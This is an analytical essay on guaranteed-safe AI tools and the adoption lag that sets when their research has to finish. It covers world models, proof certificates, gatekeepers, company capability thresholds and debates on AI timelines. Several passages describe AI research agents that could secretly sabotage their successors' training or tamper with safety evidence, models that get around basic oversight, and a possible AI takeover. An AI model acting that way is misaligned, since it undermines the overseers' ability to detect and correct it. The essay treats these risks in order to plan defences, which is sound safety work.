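# Adoption Lag and the Deadline for Guaranteed-Safe AI Tools

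## What guaranteed-safe AI tools are and what it means to be ready in time

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs for AI systems that carry a mathematical bound on the chance that they cause harm. Most developers today judge safety by testing. They ask a model many questions, or have skilled people try to provoke it into bad behaviour, and release it if little goes wrong. The designer of a guaranteed-safe system instead starts with a mathematical description of the AI's environment and a formal definition of an acceptable outcome. A computer then checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the definition. Control engineers have long worked this way on narrow problems such as aircraft controllers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the extension to powerful AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio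 and Stuart Russell.

A guaranteed-safe AI tool protects people only once it is in use. Before then, regulators have to accept it, companies have to buy it and engineers have to install it. All of that takes time, so the research has to end well before the danger begins. Working out how long before requires being clear about what the tool is and what people mean by "ready."

### The parts of the design, on an electricity grid

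An AI that balances an electricity grid decides which power stations to turn up and when batteries should charge, so that supply matches demand from moment to moment. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed grid balancing as one of the early test areas to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. The document is the founding thesis of ARIA's programme on guaranteed-safe AI, which David Dalrymple directed at the time.

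The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For the grid, it includes the limits of each power station, the capacity of each line, and equations for how the grid's frequency drifts when supply and demand differ. It assigns probabilities to some unknowns, such as the error in a wind forecast. But nobody can put a sensible probability on whether a particular steelworks will start its furnace at four o'clock, so the model allows both cases and the proof has to hold in either. To allow for this, the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues has the world model return a set of probability distributions over what happens next for each state and action, rather than just one.

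The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A grid engineer might require that, except with some tiny probability, the frequency stays within set limits and no line carries more than its rated load. Dalrymple's thesis gives a more ambitious example, in which there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that anyone who would have escaped harm had the AI done nothing comes to harm under its control. A blackout that a storm would have caused anyway therefore doesn't count against the AI. Defining "doing nothing" is awkward because a grid with no controller soon fails, so it has to mean something like leaving the human operators' usual schedule in place.

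The *verifier* checks whether the AI meets the specification, given the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom and a sound mathematical bound on the chance of failure at 9. They want at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. Proofs at that level have always required a great deal of specialist labour. A *proof certificate* is evidence of a property that a small, trusted program can check. An untrusted AI can therefore do the work of finding the proof, because a false certificate will fail the check.

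A barrier certificate, one of the kinds on Dalrymple's list, shows how so much can rest on so small a check. It gives every state of the grid a score that never falls below zero. The checker has to confirm the following:

- every state in which the AI may start has a score of at most $p$;
- every unsafe state, such as one with an overloaded line, has a score of at least 1;
- from any safe state, the AI's control keeps the expected score at the next moment no higher than the present score, whatever the steelworks does.

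The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most $p$. The average score starts at or below $p$ and never rises, but if the chance were larger, the average would at some point exceed $p$. Finding a suitable score for a real network may take an enormous search, though checking one takes far less work.

The *gatekeeper* is a verified system that uses these parts to check a powerful AI's actions, and it allows only those shown to be safe. On the grid, the AI sends the gatekeeper a proposed schedule and a certificate, and has no direct control of the switches. If the certificate is valid, the commands go to the power stations. If it isn't, control passes to a backup, which Dalrymple describes as a policy that performs less well but satisfies the specification in a wider range of situations.

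### What the guarantee promises

In its general form the guarantee reads:

$$\text{for every } C \in I:\quad P(\text{harm} \mid C) \le p$$

Here $I$ is the set of all conditions that the world model allows, $C$ is any one of them, and $p$ is the stated bound. The formula means that the chance of harm is at most $p$ under every condition in $I$. Testing alone may not establish this, because a test can sample only a finite number of conditions and $I$ may be infinite. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that evaluators spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got past its safeguards within a day of its release.

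The bound holds only within the model. A heatwave beyond the modelled range lies outside $I$, so the proof doesn't cover it. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If the grid controller acts every five minutes, a year has 105,120 steps, and an error rate of one in a million per step gives a lower bound of about 90 per cent. This is a worst case, because not every modelling error causes a blackout, but the possible 10 per cent risk is 1,000 times the proved bound of 1 in 10,000.

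The same error rate adds up to only about 3 in 10,000 over a single day. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal. They also want a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions and switches to the backup when the two diverge.

People disagree about whether anyone can build such tools for open-ended settings. Andrew Dickson argued that proofs hold for systems of symbols and not for the physical world. For example, the formal checks on the 2021 Mars lander's software ruled out certain bugs in the code but covered nothing about the landing itself. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He thought that a proposal to verify the safety of synthetic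 DNA would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, replied in 2025 that a model can be cautious without being exact. She argued that to rule out infection by a virus, it is enough to show that none of its proteins can let it into a human cell. Such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that drawback. She does not expect guarantees for chatbots, and she recommends the method where the science is settled, as it is for grids. Neither critic rejects formal verification as such, and the two sides largely agree about whether AI will make proofs easier to produce. Their dispute is over biology, human behaviour and other matters for which nobody yet has a model worth trusting. A timetable makes sense only for tools that somebody can build, and what follows assumes that at least some of them,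 such as grid controllers, can be built.

### From a proof to a tool in use

Suppose a team has verified a certificate for a simulated power network. A mathematician would consider the tool ready because the theorem is true, but an electricity company can't use it yet.

The next stage is a working demonstration in one control room using live measurements, perhaps with the AI only advising the staff. At this stage, "ready" means that the tool copes with faulty sensors and late data and does the job better than the company's current method.

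The next stage is approval, where "ready" means that someone with authority accepts the evidence. A regulator has to decide whether 1 in 10,000 is low enough and whether to trust the world model. The regulator also needs reason to think that the proof applies to the machine in the control room and not to an earlier version. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of ARIA's thesis (May 2026), Ammann makes the general point that a proof has value only among the parties willing to act on it.

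An approved tool still needs a buyer. At the purchase stage, "ready" means that the tool is a product with a price, a supplier who will still support it in ten years, and a place in the company's budget, which the company may have set before it heard of the tool.

Installing these tools takes work specific to this technology, because the guarantee is relative to a world model and each company's network needs its own. Engineers have to build or adapt the model at each site, then keep it up to date as households install solar panels. In this sense, the tool is ready when all of the AI's commands to the switches go through the gatekeeper.

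The last requirement is wide *coverage*, the share of relevant users or systems that have adopted the tool. How much coverage is enough depends on the danger. If the aim is to stop a company's own AI from causing blackouts, each installation helps on its own. If the aim is to keep a hostile AI out of the power system entirely, the last few unprotected operators may matter as much as all the others combined.

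Dalrymple saw early on that a proof might never get this far. He organised the ARIA programme around the objections he expected: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training an AI to meet such a specification would not pay, and that even if both worked, "no one would really use them" because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. To answer the last objection, he made it a goal of the programme that some organisation should maintain a production deployment, meaning that the tool does its real job day after day and not in a trial. He wrote that safety counts for nothing unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". He also sketched a game-theoretic model in which rival developers' willingness to wait depends on how many years the safe route takes.

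After public comment on the first draft of the plan, Dalrymple moved the first funding for application teams from last place in the sequence to second, so that prospective users could shape the requirements while the theory was still being developed. Adoption work can overlap with research, and each month of overlap shortens the wait afterwards by a month.

The goal was modest when measured against the stages, though, because a single production deployment only reaches installation, at one organisation. Dalrymple looked for test areas where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, but he promised only a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. Getting from there to full deployment would require wide coverage, and the plan left most of that work to others. ARIA has since changed the plan's direction.

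### The latest finishing date

The timing argument needs only three quantities. Let $R$ be the date on which the tool is technically finished, meaning that a working demonstration exists and no scientific obstacle to its use remains. Let $L$ be the *adoption lag*, the time from $R$ until people use the tool widely enough for it to do its job. Let $E$ be the date of the *deadline event*, before which the tool must be in use.

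A tool protects only where people use it, so its protection begins at $R + L$ and not at $R$. Protection that begins after the event comes too late for it. The tool is therefore in time only if

$$R + L \le E, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad R \le E - L.$$

The *latest finishing date* is $E - L$. Suppose the event falls in January 2036 and adoption takes eight years. The latest finishing date is then January 2028. A team that finished in January 2033 would think it was three years early, but its tools would not be in wide use until January 2041, five years after the event.

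The sum is correct only if $R$ ends where $L$ begins. A research group may count $R$ as ending with its first proof in simulation, while a grid company counts $L$ from the day an approved product goes on sale. Adding their figures would leave out the years of demonstration and approval in between.

A tool that misses the date still has value. Writers on AI risk use the term *acute risk period*, which here means the time when advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe because no adequate defence is in place. (LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* uses a broader definition that includes nuclear war, under which the period began decades ago.) If the tool is an adequate defence, the period begins at $E$ and ends at $R + L$. In the example it lasts five years, and cutting a year from the adoption lag shortens it as much as cutting a year from the research.

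Dalrymple has a similar aim. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an outside account of an earlier design of his, describes the goal as an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period". The thesis also treats verified systems as tools for ending that period as soon as possible, which requires more than having them available when it starts.

This leaves open what $E$ is. It might be the day an AI crosses a dangerous capability threshold (a level of ability, defined in advance, at which serious harm becomes feasible), the first deployment whose consequences nobody else can undo, or the arrival of general AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Those dates could be years apart, and the latest finishing date depends on which one applies.

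## Choosing the event that counts as the deadline

The three candidates for $E$ are a dangerous capability threshold, a decisive deployment and general AI. People conflate them because all three sound like the moment when AI becomes dangerous. But they are different events for somebody building a firewall or a grid controller, because each involves a different AI, used by different people.

### Dangerous capability thresholds

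The main users of thresholds are the companies that train the most capable models. Each publishes a list of abilities that it considers dangerous and describes what it will do once a model has one. The documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of Google DeepMind. In compressed form, their definitions for the three areas that matter most here are:

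| Company | Cyberattack | Biology | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | (a) The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. (b) It can stand in for the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. | The model could replace all of the company's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. |
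| OpenAI | *High:* it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws. *Critical:* it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks when given only a goal. | *High:* it helps a novice to create a known threat. *Critical:* it helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the production cycle without people. | *High:* it is worth a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. *Critical:* it is a superhuman research agent, or it yields a generation's progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months. |
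| Google | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | It helps people with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate, or it can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. |

Anthropic has safeguards against hacking, but its row is blank because its main policy doesn't tie them to a threshold. According to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and vetted professionals can apply for one of three tiers of wider access.

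The consequences of crossing a threshold vary a good deal. At OpenAI's High level, the company must have safeguards in place before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and it must halt development if it hasn't worked out what adequate safeguards would be. OpenAI has already applied the Critical level once, to a model called Astra. It reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards, judged them sufficient, and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. The rules may soon change: Constantin (2026) reported two weeks earlier, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a revision was under way.

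Before Google releases a model that has reached a critical level, it requires a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. It also recommends how hard the model should be to steal, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. Its strictest recommendation is for fully automated AI research.

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. If AI automates its research, it plans to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for threats. It recommends that all developers at that level show that even teams backed by leading states could not use their models to cause a catastrophe, but it won't promise to meet that standard alone. Its earlier policy was stricter on paper. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version required set mitigations at each level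 and included a commitment to pause.

When a model crosses a capability threshold, almost all of the response happens inside the company that owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic also promise some help with public policy, and OpenAI promises some help with defensive tools, but hospitals, electricity companies and DNA suppliers don't have to do anything. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn that a model may reach one before the next scheduled assessment. That warning gives a company enough time to prepare its own safeguards, but it comes too late for a tool that needs years of certification and purchasing.

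Still, there is a good case for using thresholds as the deadline, because they mark when serious harm becomes feasible and are the only one of the three events that anyone measures regularly. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some threshold, the developer should have to prove safety. They expect strong guarantees to become increasingly critical starting at Anthropic's former "ASL-3" level, which covered models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. Anthropic already uses ASL-3 protections, so by that measure the tools are overdue.

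It can be unclear when a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic treats its automated-research threshold as met if it either observes or expects a doubling in the speed of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 because of models it expected to build, one day after the date on a document in which it judged that its newest model had not met it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to private data and judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's wider findings that the threshold had been crossed. These assessments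 differ by a few months, which is short compared with an adoption lag of several years. More importantly, a company can cross a threshold without an immediate catastrophe.

The definitions also change. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, clarified it in April because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and redefined the novel-weapons threshold in May. A research group that writes "before Anthropic's threshold" into its plan may find that the phrase means something different by the summer, so it would do better to describe the ability itself.

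A more serious problem is that the companies' thresholds don't specify who has the model. A model may cross a threshold in a laboratory, then be released to the public with safeguards, and then reach people who can use it without safeguards, for instance because someone steals or publishes its *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model). Google points out that anyone with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. The deadline for a tool that guards against criminals is when criminals can use the ability, which may be well after the company's own tests find it. If criminals can get past the safeguards by prompting the model in the right way, the two dates are nearly the same.

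### Decisive deployment

A decisive deployment is the first use of an AI system whose consequences others cannot undo. The companies already consider irreversibility when deciding which risks to worry about. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the harm it could cause would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Anthropic has a further threshold, not shown in the table above, for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Its main example is an AI used inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses irreversible threats from such internal use separately from reversible ones.

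So a decisive deployment need not be a launch, and the public may never hear of it. Anthropic remarks that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody notices. This is the best reason to take the event seriously, because engineers normally make things safe by finding and fixing faults, and they can't fix a fault they haven't noticed. It also makes the event an awkward deadline, since planners can't work backwards from a moment that people would recognise only afterwards, if at all. They need a visible event to use instead, and the obvious choice is the day a company gives its AI agents the access that would make such sabotage possible.

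"Decisive deployment" also has a hopeful meaning, in which the decisive system is a verified one and its builders use it to end the acute risk period. This idea descends from the *pivotal act*, AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an action that makes a large positive difference to the very long-term future. His stand-in example in 2022 was an AI that destroys the world's graphics processors so that nobody can train a dangerous rival. Yudkowsky reasoned that building one safe AI does not stop a less careful group from building an unsafe one a year later, so somebody has to prevent that. Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, objected that a group known to be planning such an act would destroy the trust it needed from rivals and governments. He preferred changes made by many institutions together.

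David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, published in late 2022, kept the same goal but changed the method. It already combined a world model, a specification and a verifier, but the model was to cover the world at large and the specification was to come from stakeholders. The design rested on the hypothesis that people could understand a model detailed enough to end the acute risk period. By the time of the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple was describing a more defensive role for verified systems, one eventual use of which would be to protect humanity against rogue AIs well enough to make it safe to release the full potential of superhuman AI.

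He also wanted rival developers to choose this route together, and he put rough numbers on the choice in a simplified model. The model assumes that people currently believe the safe route needs about 30 years of research, when it actually needs 10. A successful programme would lower their estimate to 13 years. If the route takes 25 years or more, the developers don't want an agreement to wait. Between 14 and 25 years, they would all like one, but each gains by breaking it. Below about 14 years, keeping the agreement is rational for each developer as long as the others keep it.

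In the timing inequality $R + L \le E$, $E$ is the date of an unsafe irreversible deployment, and $R + L$ is the date of a protective deployment, when the tool comes into use. Using the protective deployment as the deadline would compare the tool's arrival date with itself, so the tool would always count as on time. If the research takes 10 years and adoption takes several more, the verified system is in time only if nobody makes an unsafe decisive deployment for well over a decade. An agreement to wait is one way to push $E$ back that far, which is why Dalrymple needs one.

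### General AI

General AI is the most familiar of the three events and the least precisely defined. OpenAI defines its mission in terms of it. The argument for treating it as the deadline is that intelligence is an advantage in any conflict of interests, so AI systems that are much more intelligent than people and have different aims would marginalize human interests. Dalrymple and colleagues make this argument by comparing a chess novice with a grandmaster. On this view, a list of separate thresholds is irrelevant, because a sufficiently general system will find a way to do harm that is not on the list.

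But the definitions in use would put the event at quite different times. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined general AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Such systems could run a large part of the economy, so before they arrive, gatekeepers would have to be in wide use almost everywhere the systems might take over. That includes grids and the other test areas on Dalrymple's list, such as supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

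In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale instead. A system counts as "competent" general AI when it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, whether or not anyone has deployed it. By this definition, general AI could arrive in one laboratory without changing the rest of the economy. Only the tools that control what the model does inside the laboratory would have to be ready that day. The grid tools could come later, but we couldn't work out how much later from the definition alone.

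The companies' thresholds for fully automated AI research are sometimes treated as a third definition. They are narrower, since a system could replace every researcher at Anthropic and still be unable to run a warehouse. But they may matter more, because Anthropic warns that automating AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats it identifies develop very quickly. If that is right, a plan that sets its deadline at general AI in the charter's sense sets it too late, because the dangerous part of the acceleration would come first.

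For most tools, then, the arrival of general AI is a poor deadline. It suits tools that guard against harms from the whole economy's reliance on autonomous systems. A DNA supplier needs protection from a model that is good at biology, whatever else that model can do.

### A rule for choosing

These difficulties mostly go away if the planner sets the deadline at the event that begins the particular harm the tool is meant to prevent, rather than at the point when AI in general becomes dangerous. The planner names the harm and the party who would cause it, then finds when that party first has the means. If more than one event could begin the harm, the earliest counts.

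| Tool | Harm | Event that begins it | Who must have adopted the tool | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified firewall, which passes only network traffic that provably fits its rules | AI-run break-ins at hospitals, banks and power companies | Attackers can use, without working safeguards, a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws unaided | Operators of critical systems, and the suppliers whose software they share | Nearly all those whose failure would spread to others |
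| DNA-synthesis gatekeeper, which allows an order only if the sequence provably meets a safety specification | Somebody obtains the genetic material for a weapon | People with basic training can use, without working safeguards, a model that helps them make one | Sellers of synthetic DNA and makers of synthesis machines | Practically all, worldwide |
| Grid controller | A blackout caused by the AI that runs the grid | An operator gives an unverified AI direct control of the switches | That operator | The whole of its own network; one operator is enough for a proof of concept |
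| Gatekeeper for AI research agents in a laboratory | Agents tamper with later models or with the evidence about their safety | Agents first have both the access and the ability to do so unnoticed | Every laboratory training models at the frontier | All such laboratories, and all consequential actions within each |

Of the three candidate events, all but general AI serve as the deadline for at least one tool. For the firewall and the DNA gatekeeper, the deadline is when a model crosses a capability threshold and an attacker can actually use the ability. For DNA, the relevant threshold is the lower of Anthropic's two for biology, which concerns people with little training and comes first if models grow steadily more capable. Screening also does more against such people, because a well-funded team might build or alter its own synthesis machine.

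The deadline for the grid controller depends on when a grid company decides to buy an AI to run its grid, not on when AI becomes capable of running one. A capable model might exist for years before any company lets it control the switches, and a company that keeps people in control faces no deadline from this particular harm. (Whether the same institutions slow unsafe AI as much as safe AI is a separate dispute.) A grid company should still buy the firewall, which protects it from other people's AI and has a different, possibly much earlier deadline. The same company may therefore be early for the controller and late for the firewall.

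I think the full automation of research would be the wrong event to use as the deadline for the laboratory gatekeeper.

Anthropic warns that by that stage, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A gatekeeper installed then would be guarding models that earlier agents had already had the chance to alter, so the deadline has to be the earlier event, when agents first have the access and the skill. One advantage of this tool is that the buyer and the developer are the same company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and a company could ask for a proof certificate at the same point.

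### Why some tools need nearly everyone and others need one user

If half of the operators that hand their grids to AI use verified controllers, and the operators are otherwise alike, roughly half of the accidental blackouts caused by AI are prevented. The reduction in accidents is proportional to coverage. This may not hold for attacks, because an attacker can choose to target operators without verified controllers.

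Now suppose that a share $c$ of DNA sellers have a gatekeeper that never fails, and that somebody with a dangerous order tries $k$ sellers at random. The chance that at least one of them fills the order is

$$1 - c^k.$$

With 90 per cent coverage and 20 attempts, the chance that at least one attempt reaches a seller without a gatekeeper is about 88 per cent. Raising coverage to 99 per cent lowers the chance to 18 per cent, and holding it at 1 per cent would take coverage of about 99.95 per cent. These figures still understate the risk, because a buyer who knows which seller has no gatekeeper needs only one attempt. In practice, partial coverage does help by slowing attackers and exposing them to discovery, but most of the protection comes from covering the last few sellers, who are probably also the slowest to adopt.

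A firewall falls somewhere between the grid and the DNA seller. It protects its owner whatever the neighbours do, but the attackers it blocks move on to the neighbours. Defenders can also partly recover after an attack. In setting its security levels, Google assumes that automated defence and social adaptation would partly offset the theft of a model that is good at hacking, but it stresses that defences against some biological and similar threats are hard to build. Late adoption by a few hospitals is therefore a smaller problem than late adoption by a few DNA sellers.

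The laboratory gatekeeper has to be in every company at the frontier, but there may be only a handful of them, so high coverage need not mean many customers. However, one company's refusal would defeat the purpose. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to meet the highest standard alone, arguing that if careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Google takes the same view of its own measures, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that technical solutions are not enough unless people implement them globally.

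A proof of concept, by contrast, is meant to change what people believe is possible, and one working installation can do that. Dalrymple hoped that success in a single narrow domain would help produce a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees is workable. The deadline for a proof of concept is when developers and governments decide whether the safe route is worth waiting for. That decision has to come before the harm, so it can be needed years earlier than the tools that follow it, even though it needs only one user.

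### If the risk rises gradually

A critic could object that AI does not become dangerous on a particular day, and that a single deadline invites people to relax before it and give up after it. The companies' own documents lend some support to this objection. In April 2026, Google added a set of lower "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but not severe. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its automated-research threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

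The rule already gives each tool its own deadline, but the objection still applies to each one. If the danger to DNA sellers builds up over ten years, it is unclear which year should count as $E$.

The answer depends on how much risk people are willing to run without the tool. Let $h(t)$ be the yearly chance of the harm at time $t$ if nobody has adopted the tool, and let $q$ be the total chance that people will tolerate. While the chances are small, the deadline is the date at which the accumulated risk reaches the limit:

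$$\int_0^E h(t)\,dt = q.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year. The deadline is then about four and a half years away with a tolerance of 1 per cent, and less than a year and a half away with a tolerance of 0.1 per cent. So the critic is right that the date is partly a choice, and anyone who publishes a deadline for a gradual risk should publish the tolerance with it. Companies and funders still need a deadline, though, because they can't decide when to start work from a rising curve alone.

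Some of the risks in the table don't rise smoothly. When somebody publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking, attackers everywhere gain that ability within a day. An operator hands over control of the switches on a known date. The laboratory case is harder because a model's ability to tamper unnoticed grows gradually and the harm may be irreversible. It makes sense there to use a marker that errs on the early side, and Google has defined one. Its lowest level for misalignment applies once a model can reason about its situation and get around basic oversight well enough that, without further measures, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A laboratory that waits for proof of the danger may be relying on evidence that the model has influenced.

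## Whether slow adoption also holds back dangerous AI

A hospital that takes ten years to buy and install a verified AI tool will probably also take years to trust an unverified one with its patients. If slow institutions delay dangerous AI as much as they delay safe tools, the two delays cancel and researchers have longer to finish the tools.

To make the claim exact, split the date of the deadline event into two parts. Let $T$ be the date on which an AI capable of the harm first exists, and $D$ the further time before that AI is in a position to do it. Then $E = T + D$, and the condition $R + L \le E$ becomes

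$$R \le T - (L - D).$$

For the research deadline, only the difference between the two lags matters. Suppose that an AI capable of the harm appears in January 2036 and the protective tool takes eight years to spread. If the dangerous AI also takes eight years to reach the places where it can do damage, the research can run until January 2036. If it takes three years, the research has to end by January 2031, and if it takes none, by January 2028.

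### Why some people expect adoption to take decades

The best-known case for a long $D$ is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that Knight Columbia published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its large effects to take decades. They divide the path from an idea to its effects into four stages, each with its own speed limit.

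*Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Computing costs and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas slow it down. *Innovation* turns a method into a product. Where errors have serious consequences, developers have to learn from real use and expand that use gradually. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each round on the road had to be safe enough to justify a larger one.

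*Adoption* is the decision by a person, team or firm to use the product. It takes time because people have to change their habits and learn the product's faults. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of adoption, which can require new workplaces and new laws. Electric power did little for factories' productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came once owners had redesigned their factories around the production line.

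For safety-critical uses, the paper draws on an earlier review by the same researchers of about 50 applications that predict what individual people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical formulas that are decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. The paper argues that safety is a major reason. Epic, a hospital software supplier, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made.

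The 50 applications come from one class of software, so they are weak evidence for a forecast about all safety-critical work. Narayanan and Kapoor say that more measurements of the lag would help. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

More important for the deadline, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise mainly when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. Where that is true of a harm, the dangerous AI faces the same adoption delays as the tool, and perhaps longer ones. Among self-driving companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor compare only four companies, but a regulator that can withdraw a licence can clearly lengthen $D$ for careless firms.

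### The reply from people who expect fast change

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in the same month as the essay. In its reply, the group argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most conservative users, although the most aggressive users determine the pace of adoption. It conceded that hospitals still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis. But it cited a study from about 2024 in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which they could do without a medical director signing a contract. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

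These figures apply to only part of the argument. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can ignore its advice, whereas an AI grid controller acts on its own. AI advice evidently spreads within a year or two, but the lack of a good sepsis tool suggests that institutions hand over control more slowly.

The group disagrees mainly about AI research. The adopters that matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and put their newest models to work quickly. The group expects AI to do more and more of the research that improves AI and, in the next two to ten years, to produce systems so capable that today's limits no longer apply. Such a system could, for example, influence officials to cut red tape. The group also doubts that the two decades spent on self-driving cars show that such progress must be slow. Teenagers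 learn to drive in a few months, so it blames the delay on how inefficiently AI has learned from data.

A better learner would shorten the innovation stage. It would shorten approval less, because the authorities already trust the test a teenager takes but would need a new test for a new kind of driver.

Self-improvement might shorten both lags, since an AI that speeds up paperwork could speed it up for verified tools too. If it shortened both equally, they would still cancel. But for some harms, $L$ lasts until almost everybody has the tool, while $D$ ends with the first careless or hostile user. Faster technology helps the quickest adopters first, so it would probably shorten $D$ by more.

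### The dispute up to late 2026

In September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground with *AI 2027* was hard to find. Two months later, they and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI behaves like a normal technology until it can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply, and that if developers built and deployed such a system within the decade, the results would not be normal at all.

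They still disputed whether AI could get that far inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would need long contact with the real world, which would limit the pace. They acknowledged that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this was more likely if AI began to improve itself.

The evidence since then has been mixed. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. But by November the most important part of the scenario, AI's contribution to AI progress, was running ahead. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead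 and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down.

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the case for bottlenecks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They take self-improvement seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

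That result is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can double the speed of research that people still direct. It is evidence that full automation hasn't arrived, but not that it is far off. Others disagree about how fast AI will progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement is real but not that it leads to a sudden takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

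### Who uses AI, and for what

In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. By 2025, 51 per cent of government employees in one survey used AI daily or several times a week. But many people still used it lightly. Narayanan, quoted by O'Reilly that year, pointed out that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 per cent of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day.

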